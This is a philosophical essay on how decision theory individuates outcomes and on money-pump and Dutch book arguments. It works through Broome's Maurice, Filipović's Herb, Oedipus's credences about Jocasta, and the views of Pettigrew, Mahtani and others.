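Mahtani and Bovens disagree about which names a decision-maker may use for two patients. A similar problem arises when a person chooses for himself. The philosopher John Broome illustrated it with a man called Maurice, and Filipović (2024) retells the story in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. He doesn't think it cowardly to turn down the mountains for Rome, because he sees that choice as cultured.

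If we count staying at home as one outcome, Maurice violates transitivity. If we split it into staying at home without being a coward and staying at home as a coward, his preferences are consistent, because he ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. But if we can split outcomes without limit, we can make anyone's preferences consistent in this way, and transitivity rules out nothing. Filipović's Herb, who wants only a good return on his shares, prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about each share depend on which other share he is comparing it with. He too becomes consistent if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

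Oedipus's two descriptions of his wedding can split one outcome into two, just as Herb's alternatives do. So a limit on splitting outcomes that is strict enough to rule out Herb's case might also rule out Oedipus's.

### Five rules for telling outcomes apart

Some early proposals allowed only certain kinds of facts to distinguish outcomes. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016) reports that the economist Maurice Allais would distinguish outcomes only by the money they bring, Mark Machina only by physically observable differences, and Amartya Sen by any difference outside the mind. Faria thinks all three are too strict. Under Allais's rule, Oedipus marrying Jocasta would be the same outcome as his marrying anyone else with an equal dowry. Sen's rule would count differences in the words written on a marriage contract, but not in the thoughts those words bring to mind.

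Philosophers have mostly used preferences instead to decide when two descriptions count as two outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss three such rules in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, following a classification by Lara Buchak. There are at least two other positions.

- Justifiers (Broome): two outcomes are different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
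- Rational indifference (Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*): two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.
- Actual preference (Buchak's wording of an idea in James Dreier): two outcomes are different if and only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
- Desired properties (Buchak's wording of an idea in Philip Pettit): two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.
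- No limit (Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*): an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, however unreasonable the agent's concerns, and decision theory needs no further restriction.

Broome's and Gustafsson's rules usually agree. They would disagree if two outcomes were so different that a rational person must rank neither at least as high as the other. Preferring either would then be irrational, so Broome's rule would treat them as the same outcome even though they are very different. Gustafsson's rule would treat them as different outcomes, because being unable to rank two outcomes is not the same as being indifferent between them.

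Gustafsson also considers whether his rule makes sameness intransitive. You can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but you can between one and three. If you ought to be indifferent whenever you can't tell two cups apart, then one lump counts as the same as two, and two as the same as three, but one doesn't count as the same as three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because only the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three. Before Oedipus learns the truth, he can tell "Jocasta" from "Epicaste" in a similar way, since he knows that Epicaste is his mother but doesn't know that Jocasta is.

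### Applying the rules to Oedipus

The table applies the five rules to three pairs of descriptions. The last column covers a man who knows that Jocasta and Epicaste are the same woman but would still rather marry her under the name "Jocasta".

| Rule | "Jocasta" and "my mother", identity unknown | "Jocasta" and "my mother", identity known | "Jocasta" and "Epicaste", identity known |
|---|---|---|---|
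| Justifiers | Two outcomes | One | One |
| Rational indifference | Two | One | One |
| Actual preference | Two | Two if he prefers one description, otherwise one | Two, since he prefers one name |
| Desired properties | Two | One, unless the presentation counts as a property he cares about | One, unless the name counts as a property he cares about |
| No limit | Two | Two if the presentation matters to him, otherwise one | Two if the name itself matters to him |

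While Oedipus doesn't know who Jocasta is, he looks forward to marrying a Jocasta who is unrelated to him, and he dreads marrying his mother, whoever she is. These outcomes differ in whether his wife is his mother, and he prefers one to the other because of that difference. Hardly anyone would say that rationality requires him to be indifferent to it, so they count as two outcomes under all five rules.

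Marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother can count as two outcomes for Oedipus, even though they are in fact the same wedding. Decision theory assigns utilities to outcomes in every state the agent takes seriously, and in one of Oedipus's states these are different weddings. One might object that since there is only one wedding, the rules about justifiers and desired properties give only one outcome, and Oedipus would look incoherent after all. Filipović notes that Broome ties justifiers to whatever changes how good an outcome is, which sounds like a matter of fact and not of what Oedipus believes. But Pettit, whom Faria quotes, says that we desire prospects "for the properties we think they have", and Oedipus does not think of marrying Jocasta as incest. We should similarly read Broome's rule as depending on what the agent believes.

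Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a reason for this reading that applies even if preferences are only patterns of choice. A model has to describe an agent's options to fit the agent's beliefs, because otherwise a change of belief will look like an inconsistency. An observer who recorded both proposals as "marry that woman" would see that Oedipus accepted before he knew the truth and refused afterwards, and would conclude that he had contradicted himself, although he had only learned something. Schwarz (2020) similarly holds that an agent's options should leave out anything the agent is unsure of, but adds that this often conflicts with the need to distinguish all the available acts.

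A consistent person can also look inconsistent when a new option gives them information about the existing ones. In an example of Sen's that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a woman would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than stay away, but she stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but she has learned something about her host from the offer. Similarly, Oedipus would have married Jocasta if a matchmaker had offered him only her. If the matchmaker also offered a bride who was certainly not related to him, he might well stay single, because he would have reason to suspect that Jocasta was.

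Once Oedipus knows the truth, marrying Jocasta means marrying his mother in every state he still considers possible. He knows that the bride, the guests and the children are the same under both descriptions. The Oedipus of the play refuses both proposals and doesn't prefer either, so none of the rules requires counting the two descriptions as two outcomes.

The rules disagree about the man who minds the presentation, who would still marry "Jocasta" but refuse "my mother". Broome's rule gives one outcome, because describing the wedding differently makes it no better or worse. Gustafsson's rule also gives one if rationality requires indifference between outcomes that the agent knows differ only in his description of them. José Luis Bermúdez rejects this requirement, arguing that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under two frames. The rule about actual preference gives two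 outcomes, because the man has the preference. Pettit's idea is harder to apply. A wedding has the same properties however we describe it, which suggests one outcome, but "presented to me as marriage to my mother" might itself be a property that the man wants to avoid.

Feelings complicate the verdict. Suppose that reading the word "mother" on the contract would make this man ill for a week, and reading "Jocasta" would not. Then a wedding with a week's illness and a wedding without it are clearly two outcomes. But Filipović doubts that Broome can say in general which feelings count. In his variant of the story, Maurice would feel silly staying at home watching a documentary about mountains. If feeling silly can justify splitting an outcome, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of choosing Fiat over Volkswagen can't. Broome seems to need a list of permitted feelings. In the contract case, if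 the man would still refuse to sign a contract that says "my mother" after taking a drug that prevented the illness, he must object to something besides being ill.

It is easier to argue that two descriptions are of one outcome when they differ only in a person's name. Unlike "Epicaste", the phrase "my mother" conveys a fact that bears on whether to marry someone, so a defender of the man could say that it rightly draws his attention to that fact. Names can still have consequences. If a will left a farm to "the husband of Epicaste", and the court read it literally, the name on the marriage contract would decide who got the farm. The man would then have a good reason to prefer one name, but only because of the farm.

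Filipović himself proposes individuating outcomes coarsely, as things that a person can choose and exchange whatever the alternatives are, and accepting that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every situation. The same wedding under two descriptions would presumably be one outcome in all three columns. Oedipus's preferences would then be intransitive while he doesn't know who Jocasta is, but that alone would no longer show that he is irrational. This seems too large a concession in his case, because his ignorance already explains his preferences without any change to the transitivity requirement.

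### What it is rational to care about

Broome's and Gustafsson's rules treat the two names as one outcome only if we assume that it is irrational to care which name one's wife goes by when nothing else depends on it. Most people will accept this assumption, but it doesn't follow from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Nor does it follow from the more basic axiom that nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself, because that axiom applies only if the two names already count as one outcome. Extensionality, the requirement that preferences stay the same when an outcome is merely described differently, doesn't establish it either, because we can't apply extensionality until we know which differences are merely differences of description.

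Broome welcomes the extra assumption. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate followers of David Hume. Extreme Humeans think rationality puts no limits on preferences. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational but think some combinations are, such as intransitive ones. According to Filipović, Broome uses the problem of splitting to show that the moderate position is unstable. If people may rationally prefer anything to anything, they can always split outcomes until their preferences are transitive, so requiring transitivity rules nothing out. To prevent this, moderate Humeans have to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which no Humean can say. Gustafsson acknowledges that his own limits on what people may rationally prefer depart substantially from a purely formal decision theory.

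Filipović thinks that any attempt to limit splitting must let either the agent's own interests or something else decide what counts as a separate outcome. If the agent's interests decide, the agent will almost never violate an axiom, because the same interests also rank the outcomes. Filipović finds this problem in Mamou's proposal that a description should include every detail relevant to the agent, since Herb considers it very relevant which share Fiat is up against. If something else decides, we need a theory of what is worth caring about, and what that theory counts as worth caring about will depend on circumstances. For example, whether it is cowardly to stay at home depends partly on local custom, and it might be quite reasonable to care about signing "Jocasta" instead of "Epicaste" in a city where using the second name meant disowning one's family.

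So a money pump against the man with two names depends on a premise that isn't apparent from the story of the dean's office. Suppose he pays to have "Epicaste" changed to "Jocasta" on his contract. We can say that he paid for something he already had only if we assume that the change of name is worth nothing. He will say that he bought a better contract. If we think it irrational to care about the name, we can criticise him for that before he spends any money.

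A money pump can't provide this premise, because we have to decide which outcomes are distinct before we can tell whether someone has lost. Filipović describes a pump against Maurice that works even after we split "home" into two outcomes. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip, pays to swap it for Rome, and pays again to stay at home. The exploiter then offers him mountaineering. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time, to return to the trip he started with. Broome objected that the exploiter had taken away what Maurice paid for, staying at home without being a coward, and compared this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing that Maurice doesn't.

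Gustafsson's condition that the agent knows all the offers in advance helps to defend Maurice. If Maurice knows that the exploiter will offer him mountaineering once he has chosen to stay at home, he also knows that staying at home will be cowardly. He prefers Rome to that, so he makes the first exchange and stops. But this defence works only if we have already accepted that there are two ways of staying at home.

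### "A when you could have kept A"

The philosopher Frederic Schick used the same freedom to defend the scholar in the dean's office. In Gustafsson's repaired version, the scholar pays a small fee at the first offer to keep contract A, because refusing would lead to B. Schick replies that paying leads to a more specific outcome, namely A minus the fee when the scholar could have kept A for free. The scholar can consistently rank this outcome below B and refuse to pay.

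Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. Once the scholar can no longer have A for free, the lost chance is a sunk cost and gives no reason to choose B over A minus the fee. The same is true at the first offer, even though the scholar could still keep A by refusing every offer. The scholar can predict that, after a refusal, being pumped would no longer be a danger, so they would follow their ordinary preferences and end up with B. They therefore know from the start that they won't keep A for free, and should treat that chance as already lost.

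Gustafsson accepts some appeals to what might have been. Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. Gustafsson agrees that Abigail winning a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting the treat unfairly, because it is reasonable to care about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson go further in *Counterfactual Desirability*. They hold that what could have happened often affects how desirable an actual outcome is, and they extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that people with such preferences can still maximise desirability. Their result shows that such preferences can be consistent, but it doesn't settle whether a lost chance to keep a contract for free deserves any weight, which is what Schick and Gustafsson disagree about.

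### Reasons the agent does not have

Broome's rule depends on which preferences would be rational, not on which ones the agent has. Dreier objected to this in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote. We might be able to make someone's choices consistent by crediting them with an unusual preference, but he argued that "it might be a real violation" if that preference played no part in the choices. For example, if Maurice has never thought about cowardice and just hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, we don't make him rational by using cowardice to tell his outcomes apart.

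Broome can accept this. Splitting an outcome in two allows an agent to prefer one version to the other, but doesn't mean that the agent does. If Maurice doesn't mind being a coward, he is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. He still ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above staying at home as a coward, so his preferences are again circular.

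We can't tell from Maurice's choices whether he minds, because nobody can offer him both ways of staying at home at once. Dreier suggests asking him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and a way of staying at home that isn't cowardly. If his preferences are really transitive, he will choose to stay at home. Filipović replies that Herb could pass a similar test by preferring Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen in his imagination, and his preferences about actual shares would look no more rational.

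A preference between descriptions is easier to test. A clerk can offer a man two contracts, one that says "Jocasta" and one that says "my mother", and explain that both are for the same wedding. A man who cares about the wording will choose the first and may even pay for it. A man who had merely failed to connect two things he knew will see his mistake and stop treating the contracts differently. Only the man who cares about the wording has a preference that could justify splitting the outcome in two under the rule about actual preference.

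Baccelli and Mongin prefer that rule to the other two they discuss, but admit that it is often hard to apply. People may not understand the distinctions a theorist draws, let alone have preferences about them. They allow Broome's rule as a substitute when evidence about the agent is unavailable or unnecessary. In an easy case, such as the woman who avoids the house with the cocaine, it is charitable and probably correct to assume that she had the obvious reason.

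### Axioms that hold because they never apply

Baccelli and Mongin mainly object to redescription itself. One of their examples is Sen's polite guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. From a small, a medium and a large slice she takes the medium one, but when there are only a small and a medium slice she takes the small one. This violates the condition that an option chosen from a larger set should also be chosen from a smaller set that still contains it. If we redescribe the medium slice as "the second-largest slice" in the first case and "the largest slice" in the second, the two sets no longer share that option, so the condition holds only because it no longer applies to her choices.

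Redescriptions can also be incomplete. In a version of Allais's paradox, someone draws a ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. The first choice is between 100 million francs whatever the ball, and a gamble that pays 500 million on balls 1 to 10, nothing on ball 11 and 100 million on the rest. The second choice is the same except that balls 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Since this change affects both options equally, an expected-utility maximiser who prefers the certain 100 million in the first choice must, in the second, prefer the option that pays 100 million on balls 1 to 11. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice but the chance of 500 million in the second. To excuse them, some philosophers redescribe getting nothing on ball 11 in the first choice as "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone prone to regret should also feel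 it after taking the 100 million and drawing a ball that would have paid 500 million.

They therefore want a redescription to connect with a developed theory of whatever it mentions, such as regret, and to explain the puzzling preferences. The axiom, together with the agent's other preferences, should require the puzzling ones, not merely permit them. The redescription of Allais's paradox fails this test because each theory of regret or disappointment they examine either preserves the axiom or reproduces Allais's choices, but not both.

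Oedipus passes this test while he doesn't know who Jocasta is. Given his utilities and his faint suspicion that she is his mother, expected utility theory requires him to prefer marrying Jocasta to staying single, and staying single to marrying his mother. It also requires him to refuse Jocasta if his suspicion grows strong enough. His preferences could easily have violated these requirements. The explanation works because it separates the states in which Jocasta is his mother from those in which she isn't, rather than only rewording the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin similarly find redescription most successful for the Ellsberg paradox, a puzzle about bets with unknown probabilities, where it changes the description of the states as well as the outcomes.

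The man who prefers "Jocasta" to "Epicaste" does much worse. We can make his preferences transitive by treating the two names as two outcomes, but this doesn't help us predict what he will do next. Treating them this way would be more informative if he also paid to have "Epicaste" removed from coins and tombstones, because a general dislike of the name would then explain all these choices.

Schwarz thinks that Baccelli and Mongin are wrong to treat ordinary descriptions as the default. Anyone using expected utility theory has to specify what outcomes are, and it is not obvious why they should be sums of money or slices of cake. Economists often define utility over material goods because they want to predict what people will buy. Philosophers usually want a general account of how to act given one's goals and information, and people's goals include being polite and avoiding regret. If outcomes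 are complete ways the world might be, or specify everything the agent cares about, they already include politeness and regret and don't need to be redescribed.

### Acting well on an odd desire

Schwarz also objects to the limits that Broome and Gustafsson propose. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x, chooses it whenever she can, and pays to get it. If x and y count as the same outcome, her utility function can't assign them different values, so she seems to violate expected utility theory when she pays. Schwarz thinks that she acts exactly as she should given what she wants, and that any irrationality is in her preference rather than her choice.

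The man with two names, for example, wants "Jocasta" on his marriage contract and pays a small fee to get it, which is a sensible way to satisfy a strange desire. Saying that he has failed to maximise expected utility makes him sound like someone who wants one thing and carelessly buys another.

Broome can reply with the second of his two solutions to the problem of splitting, which is to allow any distinction between outcomes and impose requirements of indifference, instead of restricting what counts as an outcome. Then the two contracts are different outcomes, the man maximises expected utility when he pays, and his mistake is to value the name at all. This is very close to Schwarz's own description of him. Filipović reports that Broome thought the two solutions amount to the same condition. We would criticise the same people under either solution, but for different things, and the requirement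 of indifference gives the more natural account of someone who knows what he wants and gets it.

Gustafsson's money pumps are harder to reconcile with Schwarz's view, because they work only if there is a limit on what counts as a different outcome. Schwarz accepts that without such a limit any behaviour fits expected utility theory, and thinks this is as it should be, because for any way of behaving we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way. If Schwarz is right, a series of trades can't show that someone is irrational unless we know independently what they want. If the scholar in the dean's office cares only about salary and prestige, he wasted the $60. But if he also enjoys exchanging contracts with the dean, we would have to know how much before we could say he had lost anything.

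## Checking for a sure loss while the identity is unknown

Bets on matters of fact avoid most of this difficulty, because we can suppose that the bettor wants only the money. Say that Oedipus, before the wedding, trades tickets on who is in the palace at Thebes tonight, and that each extra coin matters as much to him as the last. A ticket that pays 1 if Jocasta is there is worth 0.80 to him, since the queen is usually at home. A ticket that pays 1 if his mother is there is worth only 0.10 to him, since he believes his mother is Merope, who lives in Corinth and seldom travels.

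A trader sells Oedipus the first ticket for 0.80 and buys the second from him for 0.10, so Oedipus has paid a net 0.70. He will collect 1 if Jocasta is in the palace, and he will owe 1 if his mother is. If Jocasta is his mother, these payments cancel, and he loses 0.70 whether or not she is in the palace.

The table lists every combination he has not ruled out. Its credences are one assignment that fits both prices and his credence of 0.01 that Jocasta is his mother.

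| Jocasta is his mother | Jocasta is in the palace | His mother is in the palace | Credence | Oedipus's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.008 | −0.70 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.002 | −0.70 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.072 | −0.70 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.720 | +0.30 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.020 | −1.70 |
| No | No | No | 0.178 | −0.70 |

He loses in five of the six rows, but a Dutch book requires a loss in all six. He gains in the remaining row, which he considers by far the most likely. Weighted by his credences, the gain exactly balances the losses (0.216 − 0.182 − 0.034 = 0), as it should when someone trades at prices he thinks fair.

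### How far apart the prices may be

Some prices would let the trader guarantee Oedipus a loss. Suppose Oedipus is much more suspicious and would pay 0.50 for a third ticket, which pays 1 if Jocasta is his mother. The trader makes the same two trades as before and also sells him this ticket, so Oedipus has paid a net 1.20. If Jocasta is his mother, the third ticket pays 1 and the other two cancel. If she isn't, the third ticket pays nothing and the other two bring him at most 1, which happens when Jocasta is in the palace and his mother is not. He never gets back more than 1, so he loses at least 0.20 in every row. This is a Dutch book, and the trader needs to know only Oedipus's three prices to make it.

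The general rule follows from the fact that, if Jocasta is his mother, either both women are in the palace or neither is. Write J for "Jocasta is in the palace", M for "my mother is in the palace" and I for "Jocasta is my mother". J can be true without M only if I is false, so

Cr(J) − Cr(M) ≤ Cr(J and not M) ≤ 1 − Cr(I).

The first step holds because Cr(J) is the sum of Cr(J and M) and Cr(J and not M), and Cr(J and M) can't exceed Cr(M). The same reasoning applies with J and M exchanged. So the gap between the two prices can't exceed his credence that the identity is false. A gap of 0.70 requires a credence of at most 0.30 that Jocasta is his mother, and the Oedipus who gives it 0.01 is well within the limit. The limit falls as he grows more suspicious, and if he becomes certain, the prices have to be equal.

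### Hacking's question about worlds

One might object that the last four rows of the table shouldn't count. Jocasta is in fact Oedipus's mother, and if Kripke was right about parentage, those rows describe situations that could never have arisen. The two-ticket trade would then lose 0.70 in every metaphysically possible world.

Ian Hacking answered this in 1967, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed his answer. In a Dutch book argument, someone counts as irrational if they make a series of choices when another series, such as refusing every bet, would have turned out better in every world of some set. The argument's conclusion therefore depends on which worlds are in the set. If the set contained only the actual world, anyone who lost a bet would count as irrational, even though a rational choice can turn out badly. If it contained only the metaphysically possible worlds, people would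 still count as irrational for lacking evidence. For example, someone who doesn't know that the activist Stokely Carmichael became Kwame Ture may not have ruled out that Ella Baker was a mentor to Carmichael but not to Ture, which is metaphysically impossible. Pettigrew thinks even the set of logically possible worlds is too small, because a person may not have reasoned long enough to rule out a world with finitely many prime numbers.

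These verdicts rest on a rough idea of rationality as doing the best you can with limited resources, judged from your own limited perspective. On this view, the worlds that matter are the personally possible ones, which List also uses. If refusing the bets is better in all of those worlds, the agent is in a position to see that. If refusing is better only in a smaller set, someone better informed can see the mistake but the agent can't.

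Pettigrew counts a world as open until perception, testimony, reasoning or some other mental activity rules it out, whatever the agent believes or knows. What a piece of news rules out depends on what the agent has already ruled out. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out an English victory only for someone who has learned that there is one winner and that South Africa and England are different teams. Similarly, if a servant tells Oedipus that Jocasta is in the palace, he can rule out the worlds where Jocasta is elsewhere, but not the worlds where his mother is elsewhere.

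Once we have chosen a set of worlds, we can use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's to test whether an agent's credences allow a sure loss. For each world, we write 1 for every sentence that is true there and 0 for every sentence that is false. For J, M and I, in that order, the six rows of the table give (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). De Finetti proved that some set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's credences, loses in every chosen world if and only if those credences are not a weighted average of the lists. (The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.) Oedipus's credences are (0.80, 0.10, 0.01), and the credence column of the table supplies weights that produce them, so they pass. If we delete the last four rows, every weighted average of the two remaining lists gives J and M the same number, so his credences fail.

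The resulting norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, is that your credences ought to be a weighted average of the lists for your personally possible worlds. It is weaker than the usual requirement, which uses all and only the logically possible worlds and so requires certainty in every tautology, however complicated. How much Personal Probabilism requires depends on what you have worked out. In Pettigrew's example, you have credences in A, in B and in a third sentence that is in fact "A or B", but you haven't noticed how the third is built from the others. Eight worlds are personally possible for you, so any three credences are permissible. Once you notice, your credence in the third sentence must be at least as high as your credence in either of the others and no higher than their sum. If you then learn that A and B can't both be true, it must equal the sum.

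The limit on Oedipus's prices also depends on his noticing that if Jocasta is his mother, then Jocasta and his mother are always in the same place. If he had missed this, two more rows would be open, and the limit would disappear.

The same choice of worlds matters for an argument about accuracy that doesn't involve betting, which Mahtani presents in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. With credences of 0.80 in J and 0.10 in M, Oedipus scores 0.85 if Jocasta is his mother and is in the palace, and 0.65 if she is his mother and is out. Credences of 0.45 in each would score 0.605 and 0.405, which is better in both cases. But if Jocasta is in the palace and his mother is a different woman in Corinth, his credences score 0.05 and the alternative scores 0.505. The alternative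 is more accurate in every world only if we leave out the worlds where Jocasta and his mother are different women, which he hasn't ruled out.

### Other meanings of a guaranteed loss

Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument in 1926, also gave a reason to think that it reveals more than a risk of losing money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* quotes him as saying that a person who broke the laws of probability would make choices that depended on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Brad Armendt later called this "divided-mind" inconsistency, meaning that the person evaluates the same option in two conflicting ways. This seems at first to describe Oedipus, who values a ticket on one woman's whereabouts at 0.80 under one description and at 0.10 under another.

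But the two tickets are guaranteed to pay the same only in worlds where Jocasta is his mother. In worlds where she isn't, the tickets are on different women, and Oedipus has one evaluation of each. He would have a divided mind if he knew that the tickets were equivalent and still priced them differently. Ramsey's remark therefore doesn't settle which worlds count, because we have to know that before we can say that two forms of words offer the same option.

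The encyclopedia also notes that "sure loss" is ambiguous. The loss might be logically or metaphysically necessary, or it might be one that somebody can foresee, which raises the question of whether that must be the agent. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015), Mahtani proposed a different reading, which compares incoherent credences to inconsistent beliefs. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes all of them true. Likewise, she suggests, credences are incoherent if some set of bets that the agent thinks fair would lose under every interpretation of those words. We can picture a bookie who sees the agent's credences and understands words such as "and", "not" and "all", but doesn't know what "whale" or "palace" means.

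This bookie could not be sure of beating Oedipus with two tickets. For all the bookie can tell, "Jocasta" refers to someone in the palace and "my mother" to someone who is not, in which case Oedipus gains 0.30. With the third ticket at 0.50, the bookie can be sure of winning if "is" in "Jocasta is my mother" counts as a logical word meaning identity. The three tickets then cost 1.20 in total and return at most 1, whatever the other words mean.

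We can apply Mahtani's test without finding out what Oedipus has ruled out, but, at least for Pettigrew's purposes, it is too strict about logic. A beginner may reasonably doubt Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, until she has filled in its truth table, but she counts as incoherent from the start because the law is true under every interpretation. The test is also lenient about meaning. Someone who knows that writers are authors could price "Orwell is a writer" far above "Orwell is an author" and still pass, because under some interpretations only the first is true.

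The table compares the main readings.

| Where the bets must lose | Oedipus, two tickets | Oedipus, three tickets, identity priced at 0.50 | Beginner who doubts Peirce's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the actual world | Sure loss | Sure loss | Sure loss |
| In every metaphysically possible world | Sure loss, if nobody could have had another mother | Sure loss | Sure loss |
| In every logically possible world, counting identity as part of logic | No sure loss | Sure loss | Sure loss |
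| In every personally possible world | No sure loss | Sure loss, if he sees how the tickets are connected | No sure loss until she works it out |
| Under every interpretation | No sure loss | Sure loss | Sure loss |

Mahtani has since come to doubt that any of these readings can support a conclusion about rationality. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* she considers three ways of dealing with the variety. The first is to combine the readings. If losing on one reading is enough to make an agent irrational, nearly everyone is irrational, because one reading considers only the actual world. But if an agent has to lose on all of them, nobody is. The second is to accept every reading and give each its own sense of "irrational", but the word would then mean very little. The third is to select one reading as correct. People usually reject the metaphysical reading because it makes someone irrational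 for doubting that George Orwell is Eric Blair. Mahtani argues that they are relying on a judgement about who is rational, which is what the Dutch book was supposed to establish. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion can therefore reject the choice of reading.

Pettigrew can reply that his selection rests on a general view of rationality, not on which people he wants to count as rational. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a philosopher who thinks that rationality requires certainty in all logical truths will reject the general view too. Mahtani also allows that we might define rationality and freedom from Dutch books in terms of each other, though then neither could justify claims about the other.

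Mahtani's doubts don't count against Oedipus in the two-ticket case. If nobody can defend one reading without begging the question, nobody can use the loss of 0.70 to prove him irrational. Her doubts do weaken the case against the more suspicious Oedipus with three tickets, because she would call it arbitrary to rely on agreement among the readings that philosophers happen to have defended. Still, he loses on all five, including the one that makes the most allowance for his ignorance, and that is some evidence against him.

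### Losing to someone who knows more

The same issue arises for money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* credits Thomas Schwartz (1986) with the rule that the exploiter must not rely on knowledge that the agent lacks. The encyclopedia makes a similar distinction for bets. If an agent's credences are incoherent, anyone can deduce the loss from the agent's own beliefs and values, so the defect is internal to the agent. That is not so if the bookie can arrange the loss only by knowing more facts than the agent. The three-ticket trade is of the first kind, and the two-ticket trade is of the second, because the trader would need to know who gave birth to Oedipus to be certain of a profit.

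The rule also protects Oedipus from a money pump made of marriage contracts. Suppose that an old family arrangement commits him to marrying his mother. He gladly pays one coin to cancel it, then pays another for a contract to marry Jocasta. He is now committed to the same wedding as before and has lost two coins. Telling him about both offers in advance would make no difference, because in most of the worlds he considers possible, he has paid to escape a disastrous marriage and enter a good one. To have the foreknowledge that Gustafsson requires, he would have to know that both contracts are for the same wedding, and then he would not buy the second.

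In 2010, Briggs suggested amending Schwartz's rule so that it depends on whether the exploiter's behaviour matches the agent's expectations, not on how much the exploiter knows. The amendment handles two kinds of case better. In the first, a trader knows all about Oedipus's birth but sells the same tickets at the same prices to every visitor, so the extra knowledge plays no part in the trade. In the second, a trader knows nothing but takes orders from someone who does, so the trader unknowingly helps to trick Oedipus.

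Mahtani gives a simple example of such a trick. Betty is certain that someone has tossed a fair coin, and she is willing to pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. A bookie who offered her the ticket only when the coin had landed tails would always win. That doesn't make Betty incoherent, and she would refuse the ticket if she knew the bookie's policy.

Oedipus can protect himself in the same way if he knows how the trader decides what to offer. Suppose the trader is certain to propose the two-ticket trade if Jocasta is his mother, but would propose it only one time in twenty if she is not. The proposal is then evidence. His credence that she is his mother should rise from 0.01 to

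0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17,

and the expected value of the trade at the old prices falls from zero to about −0.11, so he turns it down. If he doesn't know the trader's policy, he may accept and lose, but we can't blame the loss on his preferences or his prices.

The case is less clear when the exploiter knows something about the agent's own mind. Mahtani's Charlotte has a credence of exactly 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only a credence of 0.8 that she has that credence. A bookie who can see her credences pays her 0.80 for a ticket that requires her to pay 1 if her credence is 0.75, so she loses 0.20. If we hold her actual credences fixed, she loses however the rest of the world varies. Yet she is only ignorant of a fact about herself, as she might be of her blood group, and Mahtani thinks she may be perfectly coherent. The bookie's advantage over her is much like that of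 a trader who knows about Oedipus's birth.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, trace a long-running disagreement about the Reflection principle to assumptions of this sort. Under this principle, a coherent agent's credences match its estimates of its own future credences. Some philosophers think a Dutch book argument supports the principle, while others think the argument assumes that agents are certain of their own credences. Zollman and Dorst surveyed several versions of the betting story and found that the two sides mainly disagree about whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences.

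### Can anyone plead ignorance?

List's construction might again seem to permit too much, because any agent could apparently escape a Dutch book by leaving more worlds open. Sinan Dogramaci raised a similar worry about norms like Personal Probabilism. For any proposition, there might be someone who hasn't ruled out that it is false, so the norm seems never to require anyone to be certain of anything. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no proposition everyone must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of something. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has no open world where this is false, and he would be irrational to give it a credence of 0.5.

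Because of the limit on prices, an agent who pleads ignorance is committed to other prices, which we can check. If Oedipus explains a gap of 0.70 by saying that he doesn't know whether Jocasta is his mother, he has to value the third ticket at no more than 0.30. He should then be willing to sell it for slightly more than that. If he were lying and secretly knew the truth, he would have to sell, for about 0.30, a ticket that was certain to cost him 1.

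An agent might also say in its defence that it has never put two facts together. In the play, Jocasta tells Oedipus that Laius had their baby's ankles pinned, and Oedipus has scars on his own ankles, but he doesn't connect the two. On Pettigrew's account, the world in which she is not his mother stays open until he makes the connection. Critics say the old problem recurs here, because a sentence might be true in all of someone's open worlds without their realising it. Pettigrew answers that this can't happen, because a world closes only when the person's own thinking or experience has ruled it out.

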